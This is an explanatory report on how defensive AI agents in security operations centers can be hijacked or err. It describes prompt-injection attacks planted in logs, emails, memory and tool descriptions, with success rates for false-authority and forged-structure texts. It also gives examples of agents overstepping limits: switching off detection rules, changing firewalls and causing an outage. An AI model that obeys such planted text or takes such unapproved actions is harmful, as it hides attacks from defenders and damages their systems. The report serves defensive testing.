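# Security risks that AI agents introduce into the systems they are deployed to protect

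## What defensive AI agents do and how they can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, taking actions through tools and using the results to decide what to do next. AI agents now sort security alerts, investigate intrusions, repair software, review payments that look fraudulent and handle emergency reports. An agent that does protective work like this is called a defensive agent.

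Defensive AI agents appeal to organizations mainly because there are more security alerts than people can investigate. Many organizations run a security operations center (SOC), the team and tools that watch their systems and respond to attacks. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise receives upwards of 3,000 alerts a day. Two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and in many organizations nobody investigates nearly half of the alerts. This is a good reason to have an AI agent review alerts first. But the agent has to read material that attackers can write, and it often needs powerful permissions to be useful, so the organization must defend the agent as well.

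### One alert, from telemetry to remediation

Suppose an employee opens an emailed invoice, and the document starts a second program in the background, which contacts an unfamiliar server. The laptop records all of this as telemetry, the logs, measurements and request traces that a computer system keeps about itself. Much of a laptop's telemetry comes from a sensor, which is security software that records which programs start and which files they write, change or delete. The security company CrowdStrike sells a widely used one. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor filters this data on the machine and compares it with patterns of attacker behavior, some of which the company's engineers write and send out from the cloud.

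When the activity matches a rule's pattern, an alert goes to the SOC. Much of a SOC's work starts this way. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said that alerts from security software on laptops, servers and similar machines trigger a response from their team, and 78% said the same of alerts from the central system that collects and searches their organization's logs.

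The next task is triage, which means sorting alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop of up to eight stages. In the invoice case, the agent takes in the alert and its own instructions (perception), pulls up notes on earlier cases (retrieval), forms a suspicion (reasoning) and breaks the inquiry into steps (planning). It picks a tool, perhaps a search of the mail server (action selection), runs the search (execution) and reads the results (observation). Before it finishes, it reviews its own reasoning (reflection). Simple agents skip some of these stages, and most agents repeat the middle ones many times to answer questions such as who sent the invoice, who else received it and whether the laptop has since logged in anywhere unusual.

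The agent then writes up its conclusion and evidence and proposes a remediation, meaning an action to repair a fault or stop an attack. Here it might propose cutting the laptop off from the network, disabling the employee's account, blocking the server's address or deleting the same invoice from other inboxes.

Whether the agent proposes these steps or takes them matters a great deal. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy:

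| Level | What the agent may do | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend only | Advises an analyst to isolate the laptop |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | Gathers evidence and drafts the steps while the analyst works |
| 2 | Carry out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | Blocks the server, but waits for a yes before disabling the account |
| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish with little or no human involvement | Does all of it and files a report |

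Agents at levels 0 and 1 give advice, while agents at levels 2 and 3 take action. The levels describe an agent's authority rather than its ability, so the same model can power both an advisory agent and an autonomous one. The only difference may be whether a person approves an action before it happens.

The distinction between advising and acting is less clear in practice than in the table. An advisory agent can cause harm when someone acts on its bad advice, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. Crowley considers an analyst who trusts a bad tool a bigger risk to a SOC than the tool itself. An agent that only sorts alerts is also acting if nobody reviews the ones it marks as harmless.

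### Mistakes, hijacking and harm without an attacker

The simplest way for the agent to fail is to make a mistake without anyone tricking it. It might notice that the finance department receives invoices all day, assume the second program is an accounting add-on, and close the alert. The opposite error also costs money, as when an agent isolates a healthy payroll server on payday. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that about a third of security staff (32%) said an AI security tool had never pointed their team the wrong way in the past twelve months. Roughly two-thirds said it had happened at least once, including 9% who said it had happened more than twenty times. The question covered all kinds of AI security tools, so the results do not give an error rate for agents, but they suggest that ordinary mistakes are routine.

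An attacker can also use the agent. Suppose the invoice contains a passage addressed to AI systems, in type too small for the employee to notice, stating that the SOC has already approved the server. If the agent acts on the passage and adds the server to a list of trusted addresses, the attacker has gained the agent's permissions without stealing a password. This is prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's aims, and it is indirect because the model reads the text in material it is working on. It can work because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents enlarge a system's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence it, and can also serve as attack vectors, which are the routes an attacker uses.

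Finally, an agent can become a threat actor, a party that carries out harmful actions, without an attacker directing it. For example, an agent assigned to clear a backlog of alerts might find that one detection rule produces most of them and switch the rule off. The backlog would shrink, but the organization would stop detecting a whole class of attacks. This example is hypothetical, but agents have acted harmfully unprompted in real incidents.

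Xu and colleagues sort threats by where they come from, and they put poor decisions and misaligned values together among the flaws inside the agent. Separating the two is more useful for someone judging a defensive agent, because different tests reveal them. Ordinary cases with known answers will expose mistakes. A tester can find hijacking only by playing the attacker, and can find harm that originates with the agent only by giving it an opportunity to do harm. Mistakes and misaligned values can still be hard to tell apart. An agent that switches off a noisy rule may have misjudged the rule's value, or it may have understood the facts and chosen a harmful shortcut, and a log of its actions does not always show which.

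### The confused deputy

Computer security used the term "confused deputy" for a hijacked helper long before language models. It comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates the programs people write into a form a machine can run. Tymshare's users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which features of the programming language people used, in a file in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a permission, the "home files license", to write to any file in SYSX.

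The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user did not have permission to write there, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every obvious repair fails. The compiler could be barred from writing outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could be blocked from writing to SYSX, but someone with proper access might want a file there. It could be blocked from writing to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. Hardy traced the fault to authority. The compiler "serves two masters", the user who ran it and the staff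 who installed it, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given file.

Tymshare first let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user give the program a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the program.

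A defensive agent is in a similar position to the compiler. The SOC gives it the power to disable accounts, and the material it reads helps determine which account it disables. Its position is worse in two respects. The author of a malicious invoice can influence the agent without any right to use it, whereas the Tymshare user was a customer entitled to run the compiler. The agent also reads free text from emails, logs and documents, any of which may affect what it does next, while the only relevant input the compiler took from its user was a file name.

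### Protective software was a hazard before AI

Security software has long carried this risk because it must open suspicious files and usually runs with high privileges. Ormandy (2016), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described several severe flaws in the antivirus engine that Symantec used in both its business and Norton products. Programs are often compressed, which changes how they look, so an antivirus engine has to unpack them before it can judge them. The code that does this is complicated and prone to errors. Symantec ran some of it in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault gives an attacker control over everything else.

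The engine inspected files as they reached the machine, so an attacker only had to email a file or send a link, and the victim did not have to open anything. The attacker could then run any program on the victim's machine with the highest level of privilege, an attack known as remote code execution. All Symantec and Norton antivirus products used the same engine, so they all had the flaws. Ormandy also found that Symantec had not updated some of the engine's open-source code for at least seven years. He thanked the company for fixing the problems quickly, but advised administrators to treat antivirus as a significant trade-off because it adds attack surface. His team had written about similar weaknesses in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye.

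Ten years later, attackers still target protective software. On May 20, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) added two flaws in Microsoft Defender to its catalog of actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)*, one flaw is that the malware engine handles links improperly before it opens files. An attacker who already has a foothold on the machine can use this to gain SYSTEM privileges, or near-total control. Like Hardy's compiler, the engine is a privileged program that follows a pointer without properly checking where it leads. The other flaw lets an attacker stop Defender from working.

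The most damaging case involved no attacker. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a routine update to the patterns they look for. The new patterns assumed that the sensor would supply 21 pieces of information about an event, but it supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February without causing problems, because all earlier patterns accepted any value in the 21st position and the sensor never had to read it. One of the new patterns required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to check it, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

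CrowdStrike's analysis lists the checks that should have caught this. The tool that validates updates passed the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. The sensor did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list. The company also did not release the update in stages, which would have limited the first crashes to a small group of machines.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to enterprises that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies.

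Privileged access explains much of the damage. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies put drivers in the kernel so that their software can see the whole system, start before most malware does, and resist attempts to disable it, even by someone with administrator rights. But kernel code can't fail and restart by itself after a memory error, as an ordinary application can, so the sensor's error brought down the whole machine. Recovery was also slow. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to apply CrowdStrike's workaround by hand on each computer unless they could automate it.

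The faulty file in the CrowdStrike outage was configuration data, not program code. CrowdStrike puts each new version of its sensor through extensive testing and certification, but the pattern files change between versions, and one of them made a certified program fail. An AI agent's behavior depends even more on things other than its code, including its instructions, the model behind it and whatever it is reading, so passing a test last month is weaker evidence for an agent than it was for the sensor.

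### How many organizations use defensive agents, and how freely the agents act

Nobody has a good count of defensive agents. The better surveys cover AI in security generally, including chatbots and older machine-learning tools. In a SOC survey published in June by SANS (2026), a security training institute, 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% used them as part of a defined workflow, while 43% used them informally. Bromiley's survey, also for SANS, found 78% actively using AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. That is probably high for the field as a whole, since all 536 respondents came from organizations that already used AI or planned to. Bromiley also works for a security company.

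Full autonomy is rare. Among the AI users in Bromiley's survey, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Another 54% were still experimenting or had deployed AI in a role they did not consider essential. There is less evidence on agents specifically, but it also suggests limited autonomy. In Strike48's *The State of Agentic Security 2026* (2026), a vendor's poll of only 100 security leaders, 84% agreed that agents should do first-level SOC work, but 22% were ready to automate even the basic tasks. In the research literature, Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive agents were less autonomous than offensive ones, often because defensive agents need human approval.

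Defensive AI agents are being given more authority. CISA (2026), announcing guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, described them as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments" but gave no figure. In Bromiley's data, the most common use of AI shifted within a year from spotting anomalies to investigating incidents (47%), and 39% now use it for automated response. However, only 30% were confident in letting AI confirm that a threat is real without human review. Just 25% track what share of real threats their AI catches, while 45% track the time and money it saves. Bromiley warns that a team watching only efficiency may not notice the threats it misses until an incident reveals them.

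## Mapping what an agent reads and what it can do

An organization that wants to test a defensive agent first needs a map of it, showing what text reaches the agent, who can write that text and what the agent can do after reading it. A reviewer can draw this map from design documents, account settings and a few recorded runs, without attacking anything. The steps are:

1. List every input.
2. Mark who can write to each input.
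3. List every permission.
4. Trace each path from an outsider's text to a consequential action.

### Drawing the map

An input is anything that can end up in the text the model receives. Alerts and emails are obvious examples. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists less obvious ones, such as files of standing rules, descriptions of the available tools, notes retrieved from memory and summaries of the agent's own earlier steps. Recorded runs are often the best way to identify an agent's inputs, if they include the full text the model received.

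Published attacks are a poor guide to which inputs matter. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 74 papers by where the attack enters the agent, and 56.8% covered attacks through the user's questions or the agent's standing instructions. In a SOC, an outsider usually can't change either. Only five papers covered attacks through messages between agents, and none covered attacks through the notes in which an agent reviews its own work. Researchers probably favor questions and instructions because they are the easiest inputs to test, so an input with no published attacks isn't necessarily safe.

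The reviewer should mark who writes each field, because one record can have several authors. In a web server's log, the server writes the time, but the visitor chooses the page address and the "user agent", text that normally identifies the browser. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) adds the names in domain lookups, email headers and the usernames in login attempts to the fields an attacker can write. An attacker controls other fields only partly. For example, they may be able to change the IP address in a log, but they can't put a sentence there.

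The original author of a text matters, not the program or person that passed it on. If an analyst pastes a suspicious email into a request to the agent, the request contains the attacker's words.

A map of an agent's permissions should be based on the accounts and tools the agent has, because its instructions are not a reliable source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of rule files for AI agents in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. So an instruction such as "never disable an account without approval" is often only a request to the model, and the agent can still disable accounts without approval.

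A broad permission can also include many narrower ones that are easy to overlook. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent framework that people operate through chat apps. In one of its cases, a simple request for a security diagnosis led to unauthorized firewall changes, a stopped service and a complete outage. Each step seemed justifiable when the agent took it. A reviewer who had written down only "can run diagnostics" would have missed that the agent could also change the firewall and stop services.

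The last step is to connect the lists. An action is consequential if it changes something outside the agent or stops people from looking further, so closing an alert counts. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests judging how bad a path could be by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The article also recommends a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A path breaks this principle if the agent can do something that the text's author could not. This is a form of the confused deputy problem that a reviewer can check for.

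### Why SQL injection has an exact fix and prompt injection does not

Reviewers of conventional software draw similar maps, but they can rule out a path more firmly because a developer can often show that a certain input will never run as a command. SQL injection is the standard example of an attack that can be ruled out this way, and security staff often assume that prompt injection works the same way.

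Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its code pastes whatever the visitor types into a query written in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, perhaps making it return every customer's record. A parameterized query prevents this. The program first sends the database a query with a blank where the name goes, and the database determines the query's structure. The visitor's text fills the blank only after the structure is fixed, so the database can compare the text with the names it holds but can't run it as a command.

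Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that a program combines the developer's instructions with an outsider's text. A parameterized query has a blank reserved for data, but a language model has no equivalent. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one from everything before it. As David C explains, the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a developer to enforce. Developers can put tags around outside text or train the model to give instructions priority over data. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that they will fail.

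David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. This is a judgment about current models, not a proof. Even if the model remains confusable, designers can close particular attack paths by keeping outsiders' text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but few websites had protected themselves by the time attacks peaked around 2010. Safer defaults took a decade of breaches to spread, even though an exact fix existed. Organizations now adding AI agents to their defenses have no such fix for injection attacks on those agents.

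### Other differences from conventional software

An agent may handle the same alert differently on two occasions. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, model each step of an agent's work as two random draws. The agent draws a plan *Z* from a probability distribution that depends on its memory *M* and its latest observation *O*. It then draws an action *A* from a distribution that depends on the plan and the memory:

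*Z* ~ *P*(*Z* | *M*, *O*)

*A* ~ *π*(*A* | *Z*, *M*)

An attacker who can write to an agent's observations or memory changes the odds of each action but doesn't determine which one the agent takes. An agent can therefore pass a security test by luck. Suppose a piece of hostile text works one time in a hundred, independently of other attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

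Repairs are also less exact. A simple check on a list's length prevents the error behind the CrowdStrike outage, but when a model follows instructions in a hostile email, the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can block the attacker's wording or train the model on similar examples, but the attacker can rephrase the same message in endless ways. For this reason, David C warns against relying on filters that look for known bad phrases.

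An attack can be written in ordinary language. One attack that Pandey and Bhujang study is a false claim of authority in a log field, like the invoice's claim that the SOC had approved a server. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can also mislead an agent with false evidence alone, without giving it any instructions. An agent that correctly ignores every command in a log may still draw the wrong conclusion from a made-up fact in it, and a filter that searches for commands won't catch that fact.

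Conventional software has some of the same weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's text to visitors' browsers as code, also comes from confusing data with instructions. So do buffer overflow attacks, in which input spills into memory the program uses for something else. Timing bugs can make conventional programs behave differently from run to run. Some design flaws, such as email's weak proof of who sent a message, have persisted for decades despite attempts to fix them. Attackers have also long used ordinary language to manipulate people, as in phishing emails.

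Agents also contain plenty of conventional code, and a map that covers only the model's inputs would miss the flaws in it. Shahriar and colleagues describe AgentFuzz, a testing tool that researchers used to find 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents. The flaws were of familiar types, including SQL injection.

### How memory, tools and other agents carry influence onward

An outsider's text may pass through several places before it affects an agent's actions. In Shahriar and colleagues' survey, 50.5% of the attacks have no counterpart in a standalone model because they require the memory, tools and other agents around it.

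Memory lets an attack work long after the agent has read the original text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved its hidden instructions to memory and recalled them later on other websites. A SOC agent that keeps notes on past cases could similarly save instructions from a malicious email, which could then influence a later investigation in which nobody opens that email.

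Memory can also make an outsider's claim look more authoritative than it was. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same fact, preference or rule, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source without the authority to settle the matter, such as an outside document or a suggestion by the AI assistant. Seven models then turned the histories into memories, using seven different sets of instructions.

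In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories lost the information that should have limited their use. The one exception kept none of the unauthorized statements. On average, the systems kept 26% of the unauthorized statements and gave too much authority to 17.8%, or about two-thirds of those they kept. The average rate ranged from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These were customer-service conversations, so the percentages may not carry over to a SOC. But the same failure could happen there. A stranger might email that an unfamiliar server belongs to a contractor, and the agent might later write in its notes only "this server belongs to a contractor". The note contains no instruction for a filter to catch, and it might be true. When Zhan and colleagues stored a label of the source's authority with each memory, unauthorized actions in their full test fell from 16.9% to zero.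 Without reliable labels, a reviewer should treat memory as attacker-writable if attackers can write to any input that feeds it.

Long investigations create a related problem because the software around the model has to summarize earlier steps to save space. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which these summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. A summary could drop an analyst's instruction to leave the payroll server alone, even with no attacker involved.

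An agent reads both the results a tool returns and the description that explains what the tool does and how to use it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing agents against attacks, includes cases in which a compromised tool supplier adds misleading text to a description while the tool works as before. Tests of the tool's output would not reveal the change. The supplier therefore belongs on the map as someone who can write text the agent reads. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security flaws in about 26% of community-made add-ons for agents.

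Agents can also pass an outsider's text to each other. Suppose one agent reads emails and sends a summary to a second agent, which can isolate machines. The second agent never sees an email, but the text of one could still lead it to isolate a machine. The text may also gain authority as it passes between agents. Shahriar and colleagues describe systems in which a coordinating program rewrites a user's request as a goal and puts it in another agent's standing instructions, to which models generally give the highest priority. They also cite an attack in which a malicious prompt copies itself from agent to agent like a computer virus.

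### How attackers can deliver text through logs for free

Most of these problems affect any agent that reads outside material, but defensive agents have an additional one because their job is to examine attacks. To mislead a shopping agent, an attacker has to put text on a page that the agent will later visit. To reach a defensive agent, the attacker only has to attack the company's website, because the website logs the traffic and the log goes to the SOC. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the attack and the text meant to excuse it can arrive in the same request. The attacker needs no password and no access to the internal network.

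An attacker's text can reach an agent even when the request carrying it is blocked, because a firewall that rejects a connection usually records what it rejected, and a failed login often leaves the attempted username in a log. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, used such failures to get text in front of agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. Programs tend to record errors in detail so that engineers can investigate them, which makes triggering errors a dependable way to insert text. In a trial on a test social network, the researchers had no inside knowledge of the system, and their 120 automated requests to the public website produced 29 telemetry records containing their text.

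An outsider may also control when the agent starts. Some agents start when an alert fires, some when a user files a ticket and some on a schedule. In the same trial, the flood of failed requests set off an alert, which started an agent that then read the planted text. Whatever starts the agent therefore belongs on the list of inputs.

Long before AI agents, attackers forged or cut short log entries to hide their activity or confuse investigators, a technique called log injection. Strict formatting can stop many of these tricks because they depend on breaking the structure of the log, but it would not have stopped Pasquini and colleagues' text, which sat in a properly formatted field. Real logging systems also shorten long fields and rewrite others. Pandey and Bhujang, who used artificial logs, note that such changes could either help or hinder an attack.

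A defensive agent can't simply refuse to read hostile material, because the same fields often contain the evidence it needs. *OpenSec* (2026), a test environment for agents that respond to security incidents, therefore deducts points for acting on hostile text but not for reading it. An organization mapping its agent's inputs should usually expect to keep attacker-written evidence among them, so it is more useful to examine what the agent can do after reading it.

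### A worked example

Suppose a company gives its SOC agent five inputs: web logs, emails, endpoint records (telemetry from laptops and servers), an asset register (a list of the company's machines and their owners) and analysts' requests. The agent has four powers: it can search the company's records, close an alert, isolate a machine from the network and run a script. That makes 20 pairs of one input and one power.

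Attackers can write to three of the inputs. Anyone on the internet can put text in the web logs or send an email. Endpoint records are harder to reach, but an intruder who is already on a machine can influence what it reports. The tests in *HunterAgent* (2026) include intruders who forge or suppress some of a system's records. The company's staff maintain the asset register by hand, and only analysts who have logged in can send requests.

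Three of the powers are consequential. Searching changes nothing by itself, so it can wait. Three attacker-writable inputs and three consequential powers leave nine pairs to test first:

| Input | Close an alert | Isolate a machine | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web logs | The agent dismisses a break-in as a harmless scan | The agent takes the company's online shop offline | The agent makes a "repair" that weakens the web server |
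| Emails | The agent dismisses an employee's report of phishing | The agent cuts off the finance director during a payment fraud | The agent deletes genuine messages along with the malicious ones |
| Endpoint records | The agent treats malware as approved software | The agent isolates a healthy server and leaves the infected one connected | The agent exposes an administrator's password on a machine the intruder controls |

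If the company can't test all nine at once, it would be sensible to start with the script column for web logs and emails. Anyone can reach those inputs, and a script may do damage that nobody can undo. Closing alerts should come soon after, because almost every intruder would benefit from a closed alert and the company might not notice for months.

The other 11 pairs are lower priorities but still carry risk. A search can bring more of an attacker's text into the investigation, as can an analyst who pastes text from an email into a request. A search can also leak information if the query goes to an outside service. If laptops report their own names to the asset register automatically, an intruder on a laptop can write to the register, and the number of urgent pairs rises from nine to 12. A long-term memory that draws on the same inputs would add three more.

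Counting pairs also misses attacks that combine inputs. An email might describe a "known fault" that a planted web log entry appears to confirm, making the story more convincing than either text alone. The company can test such combinations after the single pairs, starting with any two inputs that the agent normally checks against each other. It should redraw the map whenever it adds an input, a tool or a permission, since how dangerous a power is can depend on which inputs the agent reads.

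## Testing whether attackers can make the agent miss an attack

Suppression means making a defensive agent label, describe or treat a real attack as harmless. Almost every intruder would want this, so it is a sensible thing to test first once the map is done. To test for it, an organization takes evidence of a known attack, adds text that an attacker could have written, and checks whether the agent's findings change.

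Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim. The rate depends heavily on which texts the tester plants and what they count as success, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

### Running the test

The tester needs evidence of attacks, mixed with harmless activity so that an agent can't pass by calling everything malicious. The agent should get this evidence the way it would at work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a test environment, ALERT-BENCH, in which an agent starts from a single alert and searches a live log system for evidence before deciding whether to escalate. A tester could plant text in an environment like this as follows:

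1. Run the agent on the untouched evidence and record its findings.
2. Put the planted text in a field that an outsider can write, before the logging system processes the record.
3. Run the agent again, with everything else unchanged.
4. Repeat both runs several times and compare the findings.

The clean run matters because agents miss some attacks even when no text has been planted, and a tester who skipped it would wrongly blame the attacker's text for those misses. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had two Google models triage alerts in a simulated company. Some of the attacks left records with at least one field the attacker could write. With no planted text, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 such cases as harmless, and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28.

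Verdicts can also change by chance. Canale found that they flipped between paired runs at a background rate of about 10%, so one changed verdict proves little. Planted text can backfire. When Canale put fixed commands in every field the attacker could write, Flash-Lite closed one case because of them but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. The tester should therefore count changes in both directions.

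The second step is easy to get wrong because logging systems alter some fields, so a tester who pastes text directly into the model's input may be testing text that would never have reached it. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive intake into a production log system, then tests whether text in each one reaches the agents and changes their conclusions. The published abstract gives no success rates, and an organization still has to find out which fields survive in its own system.

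### Scoring more than the label

The simplest way to score a run is to check whether the agent labeled the attack harmless. This misses many of the ways an attacker can benefit. In the case of the malicious invoice, a tester should look for all of these changes from the clean run:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| False "harmless" label | The agent closes the alert as an accounting add-on |
| Lower severity or confidence | "Malicious" becomes "suspicious", and the alert drops down the queue |
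| Omission | The summary describes the email but leaves out the unfamiliar server |
| Softened wording | "Contacted an unfamiliar server" becomes "made a routine connection" |
| Altered fact | The summary names the wrong laptop |
| No result | The agent stops with an error and never reaches a conclusion |

Altered facts are easy to overlook because the rest of the output can look right. The security company LevelBlue planted text that made an AI summary show a false source address and name the computer "PAYROLL" instead of "LEET". The summary still recommended an investigation but gave the analyst the wrong address to check.

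To score omissions, testers can list before the test the facts that any adequate summary of each attack must contain, such as what happened, on which machine and whether it succeeded. A reviewer who doesn't know which runs contained planted text can then check every summary against the list.

### Which planted texts work

Pandey and Bhujang used this broader scoring to compare four kinds of planted text. The first was a command to ignore earlier instructions. The second falsely claimed authority, for example by posing as a note from the SOC's administrator. The third was a fake end to the log followed by a fake official verdict. The fourth was a command disguised as encoded data.

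They tried each text on three tasks (classifying a log, summarizing it and recommending a remediation) and under four levels of defense, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition used 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones, all artificial. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model.

The simplest setup had no defense. The next put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and added either a filter for suspicious keywords or a fixed set of permitted outputs. The fixed outputs had the lowest average success rate, so Pandey and Bhujang call this the strongest defense. The table gives success rates with no defense and then with fixed outputs:

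| Planted text | Classification | Summary | Remediation advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Forged structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Fake encoding | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The texts that failed to fool the model serve as a rough substitute for a test on logs with no inserted text. The model never labeled a malicious log harmless when the log carried a blunt override or fake encoding, so it could recognize the attacks in these logs. The false claims of authority, rather than the difficulty of the logs, probably explain most of the 68%.

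Forged structure corrupted 96% of the undefended summaries, but none of them contained an explicit "harmless" label, so a monitor that searched for false labels would have found no problem. Instead, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one example, it described a log with an obvious SQL injection attack as routine traffic.

Across all the texts and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages probably understate the danger because they include texts that almost never work, which an attacker has no reason to use. If the attacker picks the best of the four texts for each task, the average is 68% with no defense, 30% with fixed outputs and 26% with the keyword filter, although the difference between the two defenses is too small to mean much. A tester should report the highest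 attack success rate for each task alongside any average.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator of an AI analyst, based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt overrides would suppress 92% of malicious logs when classification was undefended, but the real figure was zero. The organization should therefore test the model it plans to use, with its actual instructions, and repeat the test when either changes.

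Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported much higher rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks' average success rate was 83.4% without defenses and 8.4% with several layers of defenses. The higher rates don't show that these models were weaker than gpt-4o-mini, because the researchers wrote different texts and counted attacks with more aims, including false alarms and leaked information as well as concealment.

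Researchers also split a planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would find only harmless fragments. The model reads the entries together and can still reconstruct the message, and this worked 76.4% of the time. If the agent reads logs in batches, a test should include at least one split text.

### Hiding evidence from a forensic agent

The agents in those tests read logs that someone gave them. A forensic agent, which examines a machine after a suspected intrusion, chooses what to collect. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima connected such an agent to Velociraptor, a tool that gathers evidence from computers and can also run commands on them. The agent then investigated a compromised Windows computer.

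Nakajima's planted text imitated the closing marks of the structured data format in which Velociraptor returns its findings, so that the words after them appeared to be outside the evidence. Many people assume that such a format protects against prompt injection. In one scenario, the text was in the settings of a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times. Intruders often use these tasks to keep their access after a restart. In another scenario, the text was in a reply from the attacker's server, which the agent read while investigating a suspicious connection.

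Nakajima showed that an attacker could pursue three aims:

- **Hide:** the agent reports that it found no threat.
- **Mislead:** the agent blames something innocent. In the demonstration, it flagged a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task and invented reasons.
- **Exploit:** the agent uses its own powers for the attacker, for example by running commands.

An attacker can also hide an attack by misleading the agent into blaming something innocent, because an analyst who has a plausible culprit may stop looking for the real one. Testers should therefore check what the agent reports about innocent items as well as about the attack.

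Only hiding has success rates. Nakajima tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, from a formal one that required a strict output format (A) to a casual one (D). Each combination had 50 trials, for a total of 800:

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strict format) | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
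| C | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| D (casual) | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The same model could resist every attempt or none, depending on how an analyst worded the request. An organization should therefore test with real requests from its analysts, including hurried ones. Casual wording wasn't always worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every attempt under the most casual request, but not under the two requests between the most casual and the most formal.

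Nakajima concluded that the strict format reduced the attack's success rate to about 0% on all the models. The results support that for three of them, but the attack still worked in 6 of 50 trials on gpt-oss-120B. Even for those three, 50 failures in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the format, because request A gave the agent step-by-step instructions and told it which signs of an intrusion to look for, while request D asked only for a quick look. The planted text also told the agent to reply with a particular sentence, which doesn't fit the strict format. An attacker who expected the format could instead ask for the value that means "not suspicious". This might work, since Pandey and Bhujang found that false claims of authority still suppressed 33% of malicious logs when the model could only choose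 from fixed labels.

### Newer models resist commands better than cover stories

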